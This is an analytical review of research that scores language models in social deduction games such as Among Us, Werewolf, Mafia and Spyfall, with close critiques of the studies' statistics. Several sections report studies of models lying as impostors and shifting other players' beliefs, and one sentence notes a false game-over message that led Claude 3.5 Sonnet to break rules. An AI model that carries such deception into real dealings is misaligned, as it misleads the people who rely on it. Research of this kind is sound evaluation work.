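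Three annotators read the logs to find errors in the models' reasoning and settled on four kinds. Exposure, in which a citizen says the name of the location, occurred in 125 of 729 statements. The other three are mistakes by the spy, counted among 506 reasoning steps. In dissociation (59 steps), the spy treats its own earlier words as evidence from another player. In memory distortion (32), it relies on something that never happened, such as a conversation between two players who had not spoken to each other. In character ambiguity (21), it forgets which side it is on and may try to find the spy.

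The annotators agreed only moderately on the spy's three types of mistake. Kim and colleagues link dissociation and memory distortion to poor inference, citing GPT-3.5, which they say made the most errors and had the lowest inference scores against strong citizens. But Llama 2 scored lower on every inference measure for which it had a result, so the link is doubtful. The categories are still useful for designing simpler tests. For example, a written question could test for dissociation by asking a model who said a certain line in a transcript.

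### Beliefs before and after a meeting

Votes show only whom a player suspects most. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) asked players directly about their suspicions. The benchmark, AmongUs-X, is a text version of Among Us with five to seven players, one or two of them impostors and the rest crewmates. Twenty-one models from seven families played 8,718 games.

Before and after the discussion in each meeting, every living player gives the probability that each other player is an impostor. Mirakhor calculates a crewmate's detection score as 1 minus the average squared error of these probabilities. The score for an impostor's deception is

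> deceptive efficacy = average of (a crewmate's suspicion of the impostor before the discussion − the same crewmate's suspicion after it)

A positive score means the crewmates left the meeting less suspicious of the impostor. Mirakhor then compared these scores with ratings based on wins, using 6,798 games between different models. The table gives the correlations across 20 models. The last column uses a score that combines how long an impostor survived with how many crewmates it killed.

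| Rating method | Crewmate rating and detection | Impostor rating and deception | Impostor rating and survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo from win rates | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Mirakhor concludes that win-based ratings track detection but miss deception entirely, and that no method of fitting ratings to wins and losses can correct this. An impostor can win by killing quickly or by hiding until time runs out, without changing anyone's mind.

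"Entirely" is too strong, because the true correlation could be moderate. With only 20 models, the 95 percent interval for the correlation of 0.22 is roughly −0.25 to 0.60. In the two set-ups with a single impostor, the correlations between rating and deception were 0.36 and 0.48, about as high as those for survival. With two impostors, the correlations with deception were 0.07 and 0.33.

The program also gives impostors a lot of help with lying. After a kill, it chooses a plausible alibi for the impostor. Before each meeting, it offers three possible lies, and it rejects statements that would give the impostor away. With this check, the share of impostors' statements containing a deceptive alibi rose from 18 to 55 percent. Mirakhor added the help because impostors otherwise confessed or said nothing useful. But it leaves less room for models to differ in how well they invent lies, which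 could weaken any link between deception and winning.

When models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had negative scores for deceptive efficacy, from −0.005 to −0.167. Mirakhor infers that impostors' wins did not come from manipulating beliefs. However, during meetings crewmates share what they have seen, so suspicion of the real impostor would often rise even if the impostor lied well. A good lie might limit a 20-point rise in suspicion to 5 points and still get a negative score. A fairer test would compare the change in suspicion with the change when the impostor stays silent.

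The detection scores need a baseline too. Suppose a crewmate ignores the discussion and gives every player the same probability. With two impostors among the five other players, that probability is 2/5, and the score is

> 1 − (2/5 × 3/5) = 0.76

The models averaged 0.75 in this set-up. With two impostors among six other players, they averaged 0.78, the same as equal probabilities would give. They did better than this baseline only in games with one impostor, where they averaged 0.87 and 0.88 against baselines of 0.81 and 0.84. The baseline shifts a little as players leave the game, but Mirakhor's description of detection as solved doesn't fit the games with two impostors.

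### Checking statements against the game log

Players in Among Us make many claims that a program can check, such as "I was in the kitchen". *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar game built around such claims. Five Geese carry out tasks on a map of ten rooms while one Duck tries to kill them. The players see images of the map and their surroundings. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 played 270 games, 30 for each combination of a model as the Geese and a model as the Duck.

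GPT-5.5 splits each statement into separate claims about places, sightings, activities and suspicions. A program then compares the claims with the log of where everyone was. People checked 200 claims and found that the pipeline had interpreted and judged 199 correctly. In a sample of 20 statements, it had found 220 of the 223 claims.

| Model as the Geese | Games won | False claims about places and sightings | Accusations without any basis |
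|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 17.3% | 12.2% |

The Geese have no reason to lie about where they were, so their false claims are mostly mistakes. On average over the nine combinations of models, 15.1 percent of their checkable claims about places and sightings were false, though the paper's abstract gives this as the figure for the strongest agent. GPT-5.5, which won most often as the Geese, made more false claims than Claude Opus 4.7. With 90 games per model, its lead in wins could be chance.

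Gemini and Claude both won 70 percent of their 30 games as the Geese against a GPT-5.5 Duck. But 15.4 percent of Gemini's accusations had no basis, compared with 8.8 percent of Claude's.

Yuan and colleagues sort accusations into three groups by the evidence behind them. In 45.0 percent, the accuser had seen something relevant. In 43.4 percent, another player had already named the suspect in the same meeting, and the other 11.5 percent had neither kind of support. The abstract's claim that over half of the accusations lacked grounded evidence is true only if hearsay counts as no evidence, but relying on another player's report is often sensible in a game about sharing information. The 11.5 percent is a better estimate of how often models accused someone for no reason.

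About 22 percent of the Duck's checkable claims were false. Yuan and colleagues call these lies crude because only 1.3 percent of them were close to the truth. They are judging the lies against the log, which the other players can't see. If nobody was in the kitchen, a Duck can safely lie about having been there, however far away it really was. The Geese ejected the Duck after 75 percent of the meetings in which it told a checkable lie. This does not show how often they noticed the lie, because they may have had other evidence. The Geese also make so many false claims by mistake that catching a player in one is fairly weak evidence that the player is the Duck.

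### Lies that models report themselves

Readers cannot tell from a game log whether a vague or evasive statement was meant to mislead. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) therefore has each speaker in eight-player Werewolf privately mark its own statement as honest or deceptive, while the other players judge it independently. This gives separate measures of producing and detecting lies, whereas a win rate combines the two.

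Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games. According to the abstract, the werewolves were deceptive in 31 percent of their turns. When listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right 71 to 73 percent of the time, but their overall accuracy was 52 percent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models lie often but are only moderately good at detecting lies.

The results in the paper's tables don't match this summary. They cover 324 statements, about as many as ten games would produce, and the speakers marked 69 percent of them as deceptive. The werewolves marked 76 percent of their own statements as deceptive, and the ordinary villagers marked 71 percent. Villagers have little reason to lie, but the instructions count leaving out relevant information as deception, and many villagers seem to have counted ordinary caution as well.

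Being right 72 percent of the time is no achievement here, because the speaker had marked the statement as deceptive in 72 percent of the listeners' 1,711 judgments. A listener that called every statement a lie would have matched that rate and had an overall accuracy above 52 percent. *WOLF* is therefore poor evidence about how well models detect lies. Separating the two skills is still a good idea, but it needs labels that distinguish a werewolf's lie from a villager's hesitation.

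In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared how well language models and people deceive in the game Mafia. They ran 35 games between copies of GPT-4o and took 28 games between people from an existing dataset. GPT-4-Turbo, which didn't play, read each transcript up to the end of a given day, without seeing any roles, and named two players as the mafia. The researchers took less accurate guesses to mean that the mafia had deceived better.

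| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Found both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The difference is too small to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that language models deceive better than people in this setting. The percentages come from 111 partial transcripts of GPT-4o games and 87 of human games. These are not independent, because the same game appears once for each day. Even if they were, the 6-point gap in the first row would be less than one standard error. On the fourth day, the order reversed and the reader did better on the GPT-4o games, although only 17 games lasted that long.

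The transcripts also differ in ways unrelated to deception. An average GPT-4o game contains about 29,500 words, and an average human game about 430. The human players, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, typed about six words at a time. Kao and colleagues argue that length did not confuse the reader, because it did better when it saw more days. This shows that extra days contain useful evidence, but not that 110 words of polite speculation from GPT-4o are as easy to judge as six words from a person. GPT-4o's innocent and mafia players may also sound more alike than human ones do, which would make its mafia harder to find even if they lied no better than people.

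### Voting without listening

In some games, a group can improve its chances with a voting rule that ignores everything players say. *Vote-Left* (Knight, 2026) analyzes one for The Traitors, a television game similar to Werewolf. The Traitors are the equivalent of the werewolves and the Faithful are the villagers, and everyone learns the role of each player they banish.

If the Faithful have no information, the best they can do is banish a random player. But they can't each vote at random, because the Traitors can all vote for the same Faithful player, and nobody can distinguish this from chance. In Knight's solution, everyone votes for the next surviving player in an agreed order, such as alphabetical. Each player then gets exactly one vote, and a random tie-break chooses who leaves. Traitors who vote for anyone else reveal themselves immediately, and the others vote them out the next day.

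The rule stops working near the end. Suppose that six players remain, two of them Traitors. Both Traitors vote for the same Faithful player, who leaves, and they murder another that night. Two Traitors and two Faithful are left, so the Traitors win before anyone can punish them. Knight shows that the punishment comes too late whenever

> players remaining ≤ 2 × (Traitors remaining) + 2

At that point, the Faithful should go back to voting at random. For the group sizes used on television, this combined strategy makes the Faithful about four times as likely to win against three Traitors, and 62 to 84 times as likely against four.

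These factors compare the strategy with random voting against Traitors who always vote together, which is a very low baseline. The strategy can't do better than choosing someone uniformly at random every day, which would win the Faithful only about 14 to 38 percent of games. On television, they won 35 of the 89 seasons that one side won outright, or 39 percent. Knight thinks discussion probably gives them some real information. The televised games also have extra rules that the analysis leaves out, so the comparison is rough. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026), Knight's summary of the work, leaves open whether anyone could persuade the other players to adopt the strategy.

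Few current benchmarks meet the conditions. SocialGym's Werewolf has six players, two of them werewolves, so the game starts in the phase where punishment comes too late. Werewolf Arena's eight-player game would usually have seven players left on the first day, enough for the rule to work once. Both games also have a Seer, whose information the villagers would waste by following the rule. In QUACK, a tie ejects nobody, and WOLF requires a majority, so if every player received one vote, nobody would be ejected in either game.

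The incentives differ too. Knight assumes that each player wants to win individually and must survive to do so. Most benchmarks score the whole team, so a werewolf could sacrifice itself to get a villager expelled and still share the win.

A win rate is evidence that players understood what others said only if it is higher than the best silent strategy could achieve. Karabag and colleagues showed that models playing Chameleon can do worse than a majority that says nothing informative and votes at random. Replaying games without discussion, as He and colleagues did in Werewolf, is a more direct test. GPT-5-mini's villagers won far less often without discussion, so it clearly mattered there.

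### Agreement with a judge

Supporters of game scores can reply that the rules decide who won, while most attempts to measure skills inside a game depend on somebody's interpretation. To test whether this simplicity has a drawback, He and colleagues had a language model read games from SocialGym and rate each player's social behavior. For pairs of players in the same game, its ratings agreed with the result 92.5 percent of the time, with a tie in the ratings counting as half an agreement. Its average ratings also put the ten models in almost the same order as Elo, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

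The high correlation is good evidence that a judge would add little to the overall ranking of these models, and the rules are cheaper and easier to reproduce. But the correlation is less surprising given how widely the ten models differ in ability. A judge can also often tell from the transcript who won, and may rate the winner's behavior more highly as a result.

A judge's ranking can match a game's result without showing why one player did better. In Kim's Spyfall variant, a judge that ranked every winning spy above the citizens it beat would agree perfectly with the rules. But the ranking would be the same whether the spy had worked out the location, told a convincing lie or benefited from a bad vote. Rating inference and deception separately could help, but agreement with the final result would then be the wrong check, because a spy can deceive well and still lose by guessing wrong.

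Some event-level measures need no judge either. The program records guesses, votes and movements, and those records are enough to show that Llama 2 won 11 games without naming the location. Researchers have to interpret a statement to know what the speaker claimed or whether the speaker meant to mislead. QUACK uses a language model only to identify the claims, then uses the log to check whether they are true.

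## Do games and question sets rank models alike?

Hidden-role games and fixed question sets rank language models in broadly similar orders, at least when the models differ a lot in ability. The most direct evidence comes from SocialGym (He et al.), which compares ten models' ratings with their scores on six fixed question sets. Two of the sets, ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, test whether a model recognizes when sharing private information is inappropriate. The table gives the rank correlations.

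| Question set | Subject | Hidden-role games | Matrix games | Economic games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.81 | 0.56 | about 0 |
| GPQA | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.76 | 0.58 | about 0 |
| ToMBench | Theory of mind | 0.90 | 0.38 | about 0 |
| FANToM | Theory of mind | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| ConfAIde | Privacy | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| PrivacyLens | Privacy | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.61 |

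Matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and rock–paper–scissors, have a table of payoffs and usually no conversation. The economic games are a bargaining game and Bohnanza, a card game about trading.

Ratings from hidden-role games correlate with scores on the first four question sets about as strongly as those scores correlate with one another. In the published scores for the ten models, MMLU-Pro and ToMBench correlate at 0.83. ToMBench and FANToM, both meant to measure theory of mind, correlate at only 0.73, which is lower than either set's correlation with the hidden-role ratings.

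### How much ten models can show

With ten models, the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.25 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.76, and roughly 0.62 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90. Two unrelated rankings of ten models would have a correlation of at least 0.65, positive or negative, about 5 percent of the time. The agreement with the first four sets is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that hidden-role games are closer to theory-of-mind tests than to knowledge tests. The intervals also treat the ten models as independent, although they come from only three families.

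A single model can noticeably change the correlation between games and question sets. Hidden-role ratings have a correlation of 0.65 with LiveBench, or 0.77 without Qwen3-4B. That small model answers 51.7 percent of GPQA questions correctly, almost the same as GPT-4o's 52.1 percent. But its hidden-role rating is 917, compared with 1116 for GPT-4o, which means GPT-4o should beat it about 76 percent of the time.

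Much of the agreement comes from the difference between large and small models. The four models with 4 billion parameters or fewer have the four lowest hidden-role ratings, and most of them also do badly on the question sets. Among the other six, the correlation drops to 0.43 for GPQA and 0.66 for MMLU-Pro, while for FANToM it is 0.89. These figures are very uncertain because they cover only six models. Still, GPQA is not a reliable way for a developer to predict which of two good models will play Werewolf better.

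The economic ratings are noisier, since they cover only two games and nine of the ten models are within 64 points of one another. He et al. estimate their reliability at 0.68, compared with 0.94 for the hidden-role ratings. That much noise would weaken a strong correlation but not reduce it to zero, so economic games probably also require different skills. In the bargaining game, the player with more tokens wins, so accepting an offer of less than half usually helps the opponent. GPT-5-mini accepted 81 percent of such offers and won 56 percent of its games. GPT-4o, which has lower scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, accepted 22 percent and won 76 percent of its games.

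### Keeping a secret

Privacy test scores are poor predictors of who wins hidden-role games, but PrivacyLens scores are more closely related to how well models keep secrets during play. He and colleagues measured secret keeping by the share of Chameleon games in which a model's majority side kept the secret word out of its clues, and the share of Spyfall games in which the majority side never named the location. The Chameleon measure correlated at 0.85 with FANToM and 0.76 with PrivacyLens, and the Spyfall measure at 0.91 and 0.65. Both measures correlated less strongly with MMLU-Pro and GPQA, at 0.34 to 0.51.

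GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and the two larger Gemma models named the location least often in Spyfall and also have the four highest FANToM scores. FANToM tests whether a model can track what each person in a conversation knows, which a Spyfall player also needs to do to avoid telling the spy something new. He and colleagues think the correlations support using secret keeping as a behavioral measure of social reasoning.

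The pattern could also reflect differences between model families, since how each developer trains its models could affect both results. The three Gemma models have the three highest PrivacyLens scores, while all four Qwen models frequently named the Spyfall location. Nine of the ten models also score between 93 and 99 percent on PrivacyLens, so small differences determine most of the order. The Chameleon measure covers only clues, so it misses the secret words that GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o often gave away in the discussion.

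ConfAIde's results seemed to conflict with those of the other privacy test, partly because its scoring rule was too crude. They correlated with Chameleon scores at −0.32 and with Spyfall scores at 0.09. ConfAIde counts a leak whenever a reply names the person whose secret is at stake, even in a note explaining how the reply protects that person. Gemma3-27B did this in 81 percent of its answers. When He and colleagues scored only the words meant for the conversation, the correlations rose to 0.37 and 0.73.

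### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a public site where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Wibowo and colleagues found that Multicultural Spyfall ranked five models in the same order as Chatbot Arena did on January 1, 2026. They left out their sixth model, Qwen3-8B, because Chatbot Arena hadn't ranked it.

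Two unrelated rankings of five models would match exactly only 1 time in 120, so the two rankings have something in common. But Wibowo and colleagues deliberately chose models ranging from strong to weak. Almost any reasonable test would put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of Llama 3.1 8B, and a spelling test might well produce the same order. The closest pair in the Spyfall ranking is Qwen3-30B and Gemma 3 12B, whose order was still uncertain after 9,000 games.

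The comparison also can't show that games rank models the way fixed question sets do, because Chatbot Arena isn't a fixed question set. Its users keep writing new prompts, and it has no answer key. Like Multicultural Spyfall, it rates models relative to each other through contests between them, although people judge the results.

SocialGym is a harder test, because seven of its models have Arena ratings and several are close in strength. The correlation between their hidden-role and Arena ratings is 0.57. GPT-4o ranks second of the seven in hidden-role games but fifth in the Arena, while Qwen3-32B ranks sixth in the games and third in the Arena. With seven models, the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the true agreement could be strong or absent.

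### Questions cut from games

Some researchers turn games into fixed question sets. The model reads what the players said and answers questions whose correct answers are known, but it doesn't play the game.

In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called WereBench from more than 100 hours of *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show. It covers over 80 games with 48 human players. Annotators marked the decisive moments of each game's most valuable player (MVP), who came from the winning side. At each moment, the tested model gets the information that was public at the time and chooses among nine options. The correct option paraphrases what the MVP did.

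The questions cover five skills: inferring roles, judging strategy, reasoning about deception, choosing persuasive statements and weighing alternatives. In two further tasks, the model must predict the MVP's vote and identify the players on the other side.

Eight of the 15 models scored below 50 percent on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-5-nano scored 32 percent, above the 11 percent expected from guessing among nine options, although Song and colleagues describe its score as close to random. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 72 percent, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 61 percent.

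Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have had an advantage because Song and colleagues used it to generate the questions and the options. A model may find its own phrasing easier to follow, or recognize the kind of wrong answer it tends to write. When the models had to identify opponents and were scored against the players' true roles, Gemini came only fifth, behind GPT-5, two DeepSeek models and GPT-5-mini. The two tasks require different skills, so the lower rank doesn't prove that the questions favored Gemini, but its lead needs to be confirmed with questions from another source.

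The answer key is also less certain than the one for the parcel item. The MVP made the choice in a winning game, but another option might have worked just as well, and a strong player can win despite a poor decision. Human reviewers can remove options that are obviously as good as the MVP's choice, but nobody can replay the game to see where the other options would have led.

*SocialMaze* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with puzzles that have a single solution. In Hidden Role Deduction, investigators always tell the truth, while one criminal may lie. Harder versions add rumormongers, who believe they are investigators but make random statements, and lunatics, who believe they are the criminal. The model is Player 1 and must identify the criminal and its own true role, which may differ from the one it was told.

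Here is a small invented puzzle of the easier kind, with three investigators and one criminal:

- Player 2 says that Player 3 is the criminal.
- Player 3 says that Player 2 is the criminal.
- Player 4 says that Player 2 is not the criminal.

The rules forbid investigators from lying. If Player 2 were the criminal, Player 4 would be an investigator who had lied. If Player 1 or Player 4 were the criminal, Player 2 would be an investigator who had lied. The criminal must therefore be Player 3. In SocialMaze, a program generates the statements and checks that each puzzle has only one solution, so Xu and colleagues could easily produce 20,000 of them.

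SocialMaze also has a version of Who is the Spy called Find the Spy. Several language models wrote the clues in advance, and the tested model has to identify the player with the different word. Fifteen computer science students checked a sample of the games, and in 91 percent of those games, more than 70 percent of the students could identify the spy.

Both benchmarks give every model the same evidence, which removes the effects of opponents, seats and lucky deals. WereBench also includes the lies and mistakes of real players, while SocialMaze has a more reliable answer key. But the tested model never has to give a clue, hide its role or respond to an accusation, so it could solve every Find the Spy puzzle and still give away its own word when playing the game. Xu and colleagues classify both SocialMaze game tasks as high in "dynamic interaction", although only the other players interact.

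### Can a game leak into training data?

Games offer some protection against contamination, because a model can't memorize the right vote in a game that hasn't been played yet. A clue that worked in one game may also break the rules in the next.

But models can still learn the rules and strategy advice from the web. Kim and colleagues renamed their Spyfall variant for this reason, though a new name helps little if the model recognizes the rules. Most of the generic places in Multicultural Spyfall come from the original game, so models may also have read discussions of good questions for those places.

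Written advice can affect results considerably. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, three models from 2024 won an average of 18 percent of their games of Who is the Spy without advice and 31 percent with a strategy written by people, with 32 test games per model in each condition. Advice that the models wrote from the rules alone didn't help on average. These strategies were in the prompt, where a model can use them more easily than something it read in training. Still, a model that has learned similar advice could do better without understanding people any better.

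This kind of contamination differs from memorizing an answer key. A model that has memorized "B" for the parcel item may fail a similar problem about a different person, but a model that has learned good Werewolf strategy does play Werewolf better. The Werewolf score is misleading only when someone interprets it as a measure of general social ability.

Benchmark authors also add to the available training material. Wibowo and colleagues published their game histories, and the MindGames organizers released 29,571 games containing 243 million tokens, partly for training future models. The data are useful for research, but they make it easier for a new model to learn how earlier ones play.

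Games can also become saturated. A relative rating has no maximum, but a game stops separating strong models if one side always wins. He and colleagues had each model play both sides of a game. In Chameleon, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o won all of their 30 games as the Chameleon. In Undercover, GPT-5-mini's spies won 7 percent of 30 games, and GPT-4o's won none.

If two models always win as the Chameleon and always lose on the majority side, each wins half of a balanced match, and their ratings will be equal even if one is much better at spotting a Chameleon. The claim that games never saturate therefore holds for the rating scale but may not hold for the game itself. Designers can respond by changing the rules or the number of players, but question writers can also write harder questions.

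### Training a model to play

Developers can also train a model directly on a game. The team In2AI did this for the general track of MindGames with reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and a program adjusts it toward the choices that earned rewards. According to *MINDGAMES*, In2AI's Qwen3-8B finished first in the division with no limit on model size, ahead of GPT-5 agents that relied on prompts. It won narrowly, with a rating of 38.0 to the second-placed team's 37.1. But Qwen3-8B is much less capable than GPT-5, and an ordinary test of knowledge or reasoning would rank it lower.

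The general track had no social deduction game, but training can also help in one, Secret Mafia. When one team added memory and a deduction step to its agent, the agent's win rate in the team's own tests fell from 25 to 17 percent. After the team trained the model on games played by a stronger model, the same agent won 45 percent of its games.

To test whether a model that gets better at one game also improves elsewhere, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, three games, or combinations of them. The table shows each version's win rate over 100 games of Who is the Spy against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its average score on four other benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and CommonGen (writing sentences from given words).

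| Training | Who is the Spy | Average of the four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 53.4 |
| Who is the Spy | 37% | 54.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 33% | 56.3 |
| Matrix games | 27% | 55.0 |
| Mathematics | 18% | 52.5 |
| Mathematics and all three games, one at a time | 42% | 57.4 |

Training on Who is the Spy raised the win rate by 12 points but the average score on the four benchmarks by only 0.6. The SocialIQA score, which should benefit most if the game teaches general social reasoning, fell slightly from 75.4 to 74.9. Training on tic-tac-toe, which involves no conversation, raised the benchmark average more. The combination of mathematics and all three games did best, but Who is the Spy is only one part of it. The paper's introduction gives an average of 57.39 for this combination and 42.00 for mathematics alone, but the four scores for mathematics alone average 52.5.

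The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B seems to support transfer more strongly, but much of its improvement probably came from learning to answer in the required format, which any of the training tasks could have taught it. After training on Who is the Spy, its win rate rose from 2 to 33 percent and its benchmark average from 21.7 to 35.3. Training on mathematics raised the average more, to 38.3. SocialIQA accounted for much of the improvement. The untrained model scored 28 percent on it, below the 33 percent expected from guessing among three options, and all four kinds of single-task training raised that score to between 61 and 66 percent.

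After this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model won 33 percent of its games, compared with 25 percent for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, the smaller model scored 44 percent and the larger one 71. Training on a game can therefore remove much of the agreement between game scores and question-set scores. The correlations in SocialGym come from models with no reported special training on its games.

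He et al. tested whether advice transfers between games. They had models write strategy guides after playing against themselves, then gave a guide to one side in Werewolf, Spyfall or Resistance. They measured the change in Elo, averaged over both sides and all three games.

| Playbook based on | Change for GPT-5-mini | Change for Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The same game | +51 (16 to 90) | +22 (−9 to 55) |
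| All three games | −25 (−64 to 16) | −21 (−69 to 16) |
| The other two games | −13 (−51 to 24) | −45 (−88 to −7) |

The ranges are 95 percent intervals. Only GPT-5-mini's playbooks for the same game clearly helped, and most of that gain came from Werewolf. Lessons from other games did not help either model and probably made Qwen3-32B worse.

Even advice written for the right game can lower a player's win rate. GPT-5-mini also wrote a guide to Resistance from the rules alone. It told the spies to sabotage every mission that included both of them, which made them easy to identify. Spies who followed the guide won one of 60 games (about 2 percent), compared with 33 percent without it.

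Prompting differs from training, so the playbook experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning on many games would produce broader skills. The evidence so far suggests that improvement is mostly specific to the game. If a developer has trained a model on Who is the Spy, its score there becomes a poor predictor of how it would do in Werewolf, and an even poorer one of how it would do on other tasks.

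### Cost, repeatability and diagnosis

The SocialGym tournament cost about $170 in fees for the three OpenAI models, while the other seven ran on local hardware. He et al. spent about $20 on the outside question sets, but that figure isn't directly comparable because they took most of the MMLU-Pro and GPQA scores from publications instead of running the tests.

Games also cost more to extend. A new model can take a fixed test on its own, so its developer pays only for its answers. Adding an eleventh model to SocialGym's six hidden-role games on the same schedule would take 360 games, and someone would also have to pay for the other players' replies. If a provider withdraws one of the old models, nobody can test the new model against all the original opponents.

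Fixed questions give more repeatable results than games. Song and colleagues ran each WereBench item five times, and for 14 of the 15 models the standard deviation of the average multiple-choice score was 2 percentage points or less. In a game tournament, He and colleagues compared ratings from the earlier and later halves of their deals and found a rank correlation of 0.88. That is good for a tournament with such different models, but some models still changed rank between the two halves.

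Fixed questions also make it easier to find the cause of a mistake. When Song and colleagues added a short reminder of the rules, GPT-5-nano's score rose from 31.7 to 33.5 percent, while GPT-5's hardly changed. Confusion about the rules therefore explains only a small part of GPT-5-nano's errors. In a live game, the same reminder could change the first speech, and the conversations with and without the reminder would then no longer be comparable.

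A game can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to write a question about, such as GPT-4o's habit of naming the secret word in discussion. Once researchers know about such a mistake, they can test many models for it without running new games, by stopping a recorded game just before the discussion and asking each model for the next message.

### Dealings with people

None of these comparisons shows that a model good at social deduction games will also do well with people. He and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave comparisons with human players to future work. All the players in their tournament were language models, and real conversations rarely have fixed roles or a clear winner.

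WereBench uses human speech, but the humans never respond to the model. A high score shows that a model can often pick the option a skilled player chose, which is useful evidence that it can follow a human game. The score doesn't show that people would believe the model's claims or vote as it suggested. Chatbot Arena involves live users, but they choose the answer they prefer rather than judge whether a model can keep a secret or detect a lie.

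Some strategies that work against models might fail against people. Most people would probably ignore the false game-over message that led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to commit fouls in WiS. They may also notice things that models miss, or get bored by a long and careful argument. Researchers could test this directly by having the same models play with people and comparing their ranking with the one from games between models.
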